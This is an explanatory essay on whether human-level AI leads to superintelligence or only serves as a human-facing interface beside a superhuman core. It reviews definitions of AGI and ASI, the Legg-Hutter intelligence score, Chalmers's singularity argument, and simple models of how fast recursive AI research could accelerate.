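# Whether Human-Level General AI Leads to Superintelligence or Serves as an Interface Beside It

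## What human-level AI and superintelligence mean, and two views of how they relate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the future of AI usually treat the two as stages in a single progression. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a typical sequence of three stages: narrow AI, which performs one function; AGI; and ASI, which could emerge if an AGI repeatedly improved itself.

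There are two views of how human-level AI relates to superintelligence, and either may be right. On the ladder view, an AI that matches people at everything would soon become a superintelligence or build one. On the other view, matching people is a rather odd skill, shaped by what humans happen to be like and useful mostly for dealing with them, and engineers would build a separate machine whose abilities far exceed those of people. People who argue about this often misunderstand each other because they use "AGI" to mean quite different things.

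### Where the bars sit

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat nearly everyone at some tasks, so by the time a system reaches the median on the tasks where AI is weakest, it will be well above the median elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks.

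This unevenness is commonly called "jagged", meaning that a system can be far above humans on some tasks and below them on others that people find no harder. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure it by splitting human cognition into ten components, following a standard theory from psychometrics, and giving each component ten points out of a hundred. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that would prevent a person from holding down a job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

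Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform, on virtually every task of human interest, a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever count as better than humans. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, don't qualify because each excels in a single domain. A system at expert level in everything, but no higher, would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

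These are informal markers on what Genewein and colleagues consider a continuum. They have in mind the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks. Others set the threshold for AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the variants that forecasters use, including "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, an online essay from Keep the Future Human, reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs at or above top expert level on essentially all human cognitive tasks, a standard no human meets.

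The higher the bar for AGI, the shorter the distance to superintelligence, and the easier it is to claim that one leads to the other. For example, the median person can't do AI research, and neither can most well-educated adults. An AGI that just clears the median bar could therefore improve AI only if research happened to be one of its strengths, whereas an AGI that meets the "full" bar can do research by definition.

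*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is too vague to build on, because humans differ so much in ability, education and access to tools that the phrase has no fixed reference point and amounts to a sociological comparison. This seems correct as a criticism of formal definitions. It matters less here, because the gap between a median person and ten thousand experts working for a decade is so large that the exact position of "human-level" hardly matters.

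Definitions of AGI also differ on whether it must already be able to do human tasks or only be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts existing definitions partly by this difference. From here on, an AGI must have both abilities, since learning an unfamiliar job is itself something people ordinarily do.

### Human-complete, general, and superhuman at one thing

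A chess engine is a specialised superhuman system because it plays far better than any human but can do nothing else. DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework, summarised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), grades performance (how good a system is) separately from generality (how broad it is), so such a system can rank at the top for performance and at the bottom for generality.

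A third concept, human-complete AI, is AI that can do every cognitive task a human can. This includes tasks that matter only because of the way humans are, such as judging whether a condolence letter will comfort or wound, or working out what a client means by "make it look more professional". The "-complete" echoes computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class reduces to it. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is complete for AI in this sense.

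Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that "general" does not mean "able to do everything a human can". He imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. When a visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, it fails at both. The makers are not embarrassed, because most people would fail too and the system is therefore human-level, as advertised.

His argument relies on defining an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Humans find some tasks easy, such as understanding speech, and others hard but learnable, such as playing the violin. No unaided human can learn a third category of tasks, which people tend to overlook because they never attempt them. Yampolskiy's examples, which narrow AI systems had already done by 2020, are recovering passwords from the sound of typing and predicting someone's age and sex from an image of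 the retina. To show that a task belongs in this category, he suggests estimating how fast an average human could learn it and checking whether a lifespan of 120 years would be enough. If it wouldn't, and a computer needs only seconds, then another agent can learn something that humans can't. By this definition, humans are not general, and an AI that only matched them wouldn't be either.

Unlike the machine in Yampolskiy's story, human-complete AI must share human abilities but needn't share human failings, such as being bad at multiplication. The distinction still holds, though, because what any agent can learn includes much more than what humans can do. Human-complete AI and superintelligence also don't imply each other. An AI could match people at everything without exceeding expert teams at anything, and a superintelligence could still be bad at a few tasks, such as writing condolence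 letters, because the definition requires only *nearly* all tasks.

### The two views

On the route view, human-level general AI leads to superintelligence. The same system might keep improving past human level as it gets more computing power and memory. Or an AI that is as good as human engineers at improving AI might build successors that are even better at it. When AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, this is recursive improvement, and if each gain arrives faster than the one before, the result is an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways (more scale, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AIs, and recursive improvement) and think progress is likely on several at once.

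On the module view, human-complete AI is the interface in a larger system whose core produces the superhuman results. The interface turns human wishes into problems for the core and turns the core's answers into terms people can use. Making the interface more human does not make the core stronger. The view has no single author. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) supplies most of the architecture. It describes superintelligent-level capability as a large collection of AI services, including modelling human concerns and interpreting human requests, and argues that none of this requires AGI agents, meaning unified, general-purpose minds that act on goals of their own. Goldfeder and colleagues supply the premise that human intelligence is itself specialised, because evolution fitted it to the tasks that mattered for survival. The module view goes further than Drexler, who describes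 a way of organising AI and allows that somebody might build AGI agents later.

A car's satnav illustrates the difference. The driver says "take me home, but not past the stadium", and speech software turns the words into a start, a destination and a road to avoid. A search algorithm then compares routes across the whole network, much faster than any driver could, and the speech software turns the best one into directions such as "left after the church". On the module view, a superintelligence would have this structure on a vastly larger scale, and the speech software could become as good as a human companion without making the routes any shorter. A defender of the route view would answer that speech software as capable as a human could study road networks and write a better search algorithm, since human programmers wrote the current one.

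### Four claims that often run together

"AGI leads to superintelligence" can mean at least four things:

1. AGI is sufficient. Once it exists, superintelligence follows from its growth or its research, without people having to make a separate breakthrough.
2. AGI is necessary. Superintelligence can't arrive unless AGI arrives first.
3. The same faculty produces both. Whatever lets a machine match people is, in stronger form, what produces the superhuman results.
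4. The step is fast. AGI brings about superintelligence within months or a few years.

The route view requires only the sufficiency claim, although many of its defenders accept all four claims on the list. Anyone who holds the module view denies that the same faculty produces both, and usually denies the necessity claim as well.

Every superintelligence is by definition at least an AGI, because anything that beats ten thousand experts at nearly every task also matches a median person at most tasks. The real question is whether AGI has to come first. Suppose engineers build a core that far surpasses people at science and engineering but can't follow an ordinary conversation, and they add the conversational part last. The assembled system would then become an AGI and a superintelligence on the same day, with no human-level stage before it. The core alone would not be a superintelligence under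 DeepMind's definition if it failed at enough human tasks. There is no settled name for such a system, which would be much broader than a chess engine but unable to do some things that ordinary people can.

| Combination | Consistent? | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | Yes | The ladder: AGI is the only way up, and it does lead up |
| Sufficient, not necessary | Yes | An AGI would get there, but a collection of specialised systems could get there first |
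| Necessary, not sufficient | Yes | Every path runs through AGI, but an AGI can stall for want of a discovery it can't make |
| Neither sufficient nor necessary | Yes | The superhuman core comes from separate work, and the human-like part arrives whenever somebody builds it |
| Sufficient, different faculty | Yes | An AGI does the research and builds a core unlike itself |
| Same faculty, not sufficient | Yes | The faculty would scale, but only with ideas or resources that an AGI can't supply |
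| Sufficient, slow | Yes | Experiments, chips and power stations stretch the step over decades |
| Fast, not sufficient | No | An AGI that can't bring about superintelligence can't do so quickly |

The four claims can be accepted or rejected in sixteen combinations. The four combinations that accept speed but reject sufficiency are contradictory, and the other twelve are logically possible. If an AGI builds a core unlike itself, the route view is right about how superintelligence comes about, and the module view is right about what the finished machine looks like.

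Some authors hold unusual combinations of views. Drexler rejects necessity but still thinks recursive improvement could be fast. He thinks it would come from automating research as a whole, not from a single agent rewriting itself. Genewein and colleagues treat the speed as unknown, and think recursive improvement could explode, taper out fairly quickly, or do anything in between. Hendrycks and colleagues list AGI, superintelligence and "recursive AI" (an AI that runs all of AI research and development without human input) as three separate things, and say it is recursive AI that could lead to superintelligence.

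Yampolskiy uses "AGI" to mean a system that can learn anything learnable, so he equates it with superintelligence. He concludes that the debate over how fast one follows the other resolves to a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump, "from definitions". That follows from his definition, but it doesn't show whether a machine that matches humans would lead to one that is general in his sense, which is what the two views disagree about.

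The answer affects which threshold people should watch for catastrophic risk. If AGI is sufficient and the step is fast, the arrival of human-level AI is the warning, and possibly a late one. If AGI isn't necessary, a system could become extremely dangerous while still failing obvious tests of human ability. Yampolskiy himself notes that an AI needs to surpass people in only a few strategic domains to be a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples that could arrive before or after AGI, including an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run a cyber campaign against a power grid.

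## Whether intelligence is one scale with humans at a point on it

Anyone who says an AI has gone "beyond human level" assumes that minds can be ranked, with humans somewhere in the ranking. This is easy for a single task. In chess, for example, the best programs have higher ratings than any person. Combining many tasks into one ranking is harder, because someone has to decide how much each task counts.

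### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a single scale for intelligence. It defines intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses that definition mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this pattern. An agent's score is

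$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
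- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.
- Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

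There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

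The score handles some cases well. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, and mostly repeats the best of them, scores higher because it can learn a little almost anywhere. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

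Legg and Hutter's measure gives every agent one number, so any two agents can be compared in principle. But nobody can calculate the number, because no program can compute K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. Legg and Hutter also admit that it is usually hard to tell even which of two complex agents scores higher. So if this is the right scale, nobody knows where humans are on it.

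### The choice of reference machine

K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, depends on which computer runs the program. Even a small change in K can matter, because an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, and a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of computer hardly mattered, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator. Switching computers therefore adds at most the translator's length to K, and for reasonable machines the translator is short.

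Hutter himself later helped show how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which one opening move brings full reward forever and another brings no reward forever. If the reference machine makes this environment so easy to describe that it carries 99.9% of the weight, every agent that opens with the rewarded move scores above 0.999, and every agent that opens with the unrewarded one scores below 0.001, however clever it is otherwise.

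Leike and Hutter then prove more generally that, for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. There are also machines on which AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores near the minimum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Excluding peculiar machines would require a definition of a natural one. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition. A definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

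Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, give the usual reply that the translator is a fixed overhead and so doesn't matter in the limit. They concede that the choice of translator may matter in practice, and suggest addressing this by training AI on as much data as possible from interesting sources. They also say they don't use the score literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the list to tasks of current and future human interest, though AIXI would lose many of its mathematical guarantees if the limit were strict.

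This seems a sensible way to use the score, but once people choose the tasks, the scale measures only how well a system does the things people care about. That may be all anyone needs to talk about superintelligence, but the scale is still human-centred, and someone with different interests could draw up another.

### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. He compares it to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top, even though every living species has the same three billion years of evolution behind it. If intelligence were one quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, but Kelly sees no scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember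 where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways.

Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that no single machine will do everything we do better than we do. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if intelligence has a hundred dimensions, one system could exceed humans on all of them. To rule this out, Kelly appeals to an engineering maxim that a do-everything device can't outperform specialised ones. That is plausible when both have the same resources, but a superintelligence would only have to outperform humans, and it could have vastly more computing power than a brain.

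Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do. On their definition, a system has it if it can use what it knows to reach many different goals in many different settings. But they deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to combine a system's results on different tasks into one score. Suppose someone lists the types of cognitive task, gives each a weight, and finds that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X. There will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer.

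They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with uneven abilities and a tendency to make mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier's mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that AI lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. Likewise, a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that an AI is capable elsewhere.

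Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that an AI needn't match a normal human in every ability before superintelligence arrives. They point out that this would be true even if intelligence were a single scale. Everyone who reaches the summit of a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but they can take different paths. An AI could likewise reach human level overall without ever resembling a person. I find this a convincing argument that human-complete AI isn't a required stage.

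Goldfeder and colleagues question whether humans are general at all. They point to Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him is not especially difficult. He seems good because other humans are worse. People find walking easy and chess hard, while the reverse is true for computers. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' view that evolution made humans specialists, who feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

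The Carlsen example depends on chess having an objective scale on which humans are well below the top. So it's an argument against treating humans as the standard of generality, and it allows for abilities far above theirs.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single algorithm works best for every problem, to argue for building specialists. The theorem concerns performance averaged equally over all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about mostly do have patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system beating humans at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no finite system could do well in as many environments as the Legg-Hutter definition covers. This is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of a research programme, but it isn't much of an objection to the score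 as a measure, because a scale can be useful even if nothing gets near the top of it.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote that paper, had made the point more bluntly in December 2025. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun had said that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore "kind of a misnomer".

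Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act intelligently in every computable environment, while a general one only has to be able to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. According to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, Hassabis believes that human brains, which he called "in fact extremely general", and today's foundation models (large models trained on broad data) come close to general intelligence in this sense. He accepts, though, that practical systems have to specialise to some degree.

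Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. Even if a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, which they doubt, real brains have enough time, memory and attention to solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Much of this dispute is about a word, since LeCun objects to people using "general" to mean "human-level", but it also bears on the question of scale. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop running the right program could also learn any computable task. In Hassabis's sense, then, the laptop, the person and the superintelligence are equally general. They differ in speed, memory and how much data they need, the limits that Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise. Even if Hassabis is right that humans are general, ranking minds would require some other measure.

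### What survives a change of weights

A small example shows how much an overall score depends on the weight given to each test. Suppose a person and two machines take three tests, each scored out of 100. The last two columns give their overall scores, first with all tests weighted equally and then with the customer test weighted at 80% and the others at 10% each.

| | Proving theorems | Finding software bugs | Calming an angry customer | Equal weights | Customer test 80% |
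|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30 | 40 | 90 | 53.3 | 79 |
| Machine A | 95 | 95 | 30 | 73.3 | 43 |
| Machine B | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 92.6 |

Machine A beats the person by 20 points when the tests count equally, and loses by 36 when the customer test dominates. If the customer test counts for half and the other two share the rest, the machine and the person tie. The marks don't determine which weights are correct. A software company and a call centre would each have good reasons for choosing different weights.

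Machine B beats the person on all three tests, by 65, 55 and 2 points, so it has the higher total under any positive weights. The marking scheme doesn't matter either, as long as a better performance always gets a higher mark. A system that beats humans at every task is therefore superhuman on every scale of this kind, whether or not one of them is the true scale. So Kelly is wrong that the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning, though its meaning is clear only in cases like this.

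A superintelligence by definition has to excel only at *nearly* all tasks, so some ways of weighting the tasks could still rank a person above it. If an AI beat a person by 10 points on each of 999 tasks and lost by 60 on one, the person would rank higher only if that one task counted for more than a seventh of the total. Such a weighting is hard to defend in a measure of general intelligence.

All of this assumes a restricted list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so no agent could be in Machine B's position on an unrestricted list. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that gives full reward for one agent's choice and none for the other's.

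Legg and Hutter give an example in which a less intelligent player can do better than a more intelligent one. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Saying yes wins the note every time until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about more ordinary tasks. You wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of our world, whereas Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal. The idea of a system that beats us at everything therefore depends on restricting "everything" to tasks that interest humans.

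### Whether machines have a g factor

If abilities always rose and fell together, every choice of weights would produce the same ranking. Among humans they do to a considerable extent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single general factor, g. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who described intelligence as a general factor running through all types of performance.

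Chilson and Schwitzgebel think IQ tests correlate at best with one type of cognitive capacity, and only "in one species". Language models can already score above the human average on such tests without the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who believes that even human skills correlate poorly with one another. This is the weaker part of their case, since the correlations between mental tests are among the best-established findings in psychology, whatever explains them.

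It's hard to extend g to machines because g describes differences between people, who all have much the same kind of brain. Good health, schooling and genes that affect the whole brain can plausibly improve many abilities together. Without shared causes like these, there's no reason to expect abilities to correlate. Similarly, fast runners tend to be good jumpers, but a car is faster than any runner and can't jump.

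But AI models may have shared causes of their own. Models trained in similar ways tend to get better at many tasks as developers add data and computing power. Genewein and colleagues regard "benchmark stitching", which combines the results of different models on different tests, as a sound basis for extrapolating capabilities. It would be a poor basis if success on one test were unrelated to success on another. So I expect something like a g factor among models of the same type.

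This would help to rank such models against each other, but not to compare them with people. No healthy human combines GPT-5's mathematical skill with its lack of long-term memory. A better model of the same kind might score higher in most areas and still lack long-term memory.

### What each view needs from the scale

The route view doesn't need a complete ranking of minds. For AGI to be sufficient for superintelligence, AI systems must become good enough at AI research, and the gains must spread to other abilities or help build systems that have them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can be plotted on an axis. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion can plot a narrower quantity, such as the pace of AI research.

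The claim that AGI is necessary for superintelligence assumes a single scale on which every system passes through human level on the way up. Even a single scale isn't enough if a system can pass through human level with a mix of abilities very unlike a human's. The claim that the same faculty produces both human-level and superhuman results requires something like a strong g factor in machines, so that whatever makes them better at science also makes them better at dealing with people.

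The module view requires these abilities to be separable, so that engineers can build a core that excels at science but is poor at conversation. The uneven abilities of current systems are some evidence that this is possible. If models tend to improve at everything together, that is evidence against it, because a core that was good enough at science might also be good at conversation without a separate interface. A defender of the module view also can't fully accept Kelly's argument. If it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than a human, it makes no sense to say that the core far exceeds us. The view therefore needs at least a scale for each domain, like the one for chess on which Carlsen ranks below a chess program.

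## The argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence

The argument that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design a better one than any person could, and its successor could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

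Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than people. An AI that only matches people is no better at designing AI than the engineers who built it, so it isn't obvious that it would get further than they did. Anyone who thinks human-level AI would lead to superintelligence also has to explain how AI would get from human level to the point where Good's argument starts.

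### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to explain it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as the average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

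1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers takes "soon" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step.

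He has two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. People who think the mind depends on something non-physical can resist both arguments. The route view assumes this premise.

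The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents have no obvious way to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. With machine learning, however, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it would if brain emulation had produced human-level AI first. Some people think that a system trained on human work can't surpass it, which would make machine learning less extendible than it looks.

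Another objection is that humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or that they can build minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds both unlikely, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit, or if the best minds people could build were exactly as intelligent as people. Progress could also stall at a local peak, a kind of mind that no small change improves. Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in so many ways that some way to improve it probably remains, and that designers can also jump to a quite different design.

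### The proportionality thesis

The third premise restates Good's argument that if each generation of AI can build a more intelligent generation, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. Its crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

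If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, on some scale where that makes sense, it would take 49 generations to reach superintelligence, defined here as a hundred times human level. Chalmers considers a case where the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Both processes are recursive improvement, since every machine builds a better one, but only the first leads to superintelligence.

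Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that small differences in design ability can make an enormous difference to the result. His example is Alan Turing, who was not so different from an average person but helped to bring about the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This reply is weak because it compares two people who faced the same problems. Later generations of AI would face harder problems, because earlier generations would have solved the easy ones.

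The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of "far more intelligent".

He also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, where having more of it makes a system better at building systems with still more. That ability must also correlate with others that people care about, such as doing science. The correlation can be indirect, so a brilliant programmer could be poor at biology as long as it could build a system that is good at it. In the same way, an AGI could build a core unlike itself.

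The indirect version also counts against the claim that AGI is necessary. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle begin below human level, with any system that can improve itself or design better successors. Drexler likewise thinks research can be automated without AGI.

### What copies and speed would do without any new idea

Even if people stopped looking for better algorithms once the first AGI appeared, the AGI could still outdo a person because it is software. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that digital intelligence has advantages that grow with computing power. A developer can use faster chips to run the AGI faster than a brain, and more chips to run more copies. Each copy is as skilled as the first, whereas it takes about 25 years to raise and educate a human researcher. Each copy can also have a larger and more exact memory than a person's. When one copy learns something,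 the developer can pass it on to the rest by copying files, as long as the AGI can store new memories, which GPT-5 could not.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies for a year at ten times human speed. That adds up to 100,000 years of work. But 10,000 researchers don't achieve 10,000 times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. One rather harsh way to allow for this is to count only the square root of the number of copies:

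$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 10 \times 1\ \text{year} = 1{,}000\ \text{effective researcher-years}$$

The company would get as much done in a year as a single researcher could in a thousand years. The calculation doesn't discount speed, because working faster doesn't make researchers get in each other's way. This is reasonable for mathematics, but it overestimates progress in work that involves growing cells or waiting for a model to train.

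Ten thousand copies working for one year at ten times human speed do as much work as 10,000 people in ten years. This comes very close to DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence, which is doing in a tenth of the time what would take tens of thousands of experts a decade. The square root doesn't affect the comparison, because it applies equally to the copies and the people. So a large enough collection of AIs could roughly reach the threshold even if none of them were cleverer than a human expert.

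The copies would have to be experts, though. Ten thousand median people can't do the work of ten thousand physicists, however long they have, and neither could ten thousand copies of an AGI that is barely better than the median person at physics. Identical copies would also have the same blind spots, whereas human experts make different mistakes and can correct each other.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a company could run between 2 million and 200 million copies of an AI researcher. They base this on tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and models have used an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about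 20 million researchers.

This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that all the chips would be used for research, though many of them serve customers. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the AI workforce would be far larger than the thousands of researchers at the leading companies. If a company with 2,000 human researchers added 20 million artificial ones, its headcount would rise about 10,000-fold and, under the square-root rule, its effective workforce would rise about 100-fold.

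The first AGI might be much more expensive than this, but its cost would probably fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms together cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload by three quarters each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced AI could need more computing power, which would offset some of the saving.

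So the second premise has good support even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Many copies of an AGI as good as a human expert, running at high speed, would be better than any single expert. It's less clear that they would have new kinds of ability. A thousand years of work by one competent person can't always replace a better idea, and Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

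### The feedback loop

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described what would happen if a workforce of AIs improved itself. Chalmers quotes a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In it, computer designers double the speed of computers every two years, and then human-level AIs take over the designing. After two years, the AIs' speed doubles. They can now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are.

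This leaves out the possibility that each doubling is harder than the last. Economists include it by using a model of how research drives growth. Let A be the level of software, for example how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of software is

$$g = k \times R^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
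- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, which is the square-root rule again.
- β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of the software level makes further progress 1.4 times slower for the same amount of effort.

Suppose AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the greater difficulty, and slows down if λ is smaller.

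With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.35 and the same β, each takes about 1.11 times as long. Assuming the first doubling takes a year, the table shows the difference over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better. The last row uses values that Chan and colleagues averaged from estimates for three areas of AI research.

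| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Pace afterwards, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 16.7 years | 0.35 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years | the same |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 2 times |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 3.9 years | 15 times |

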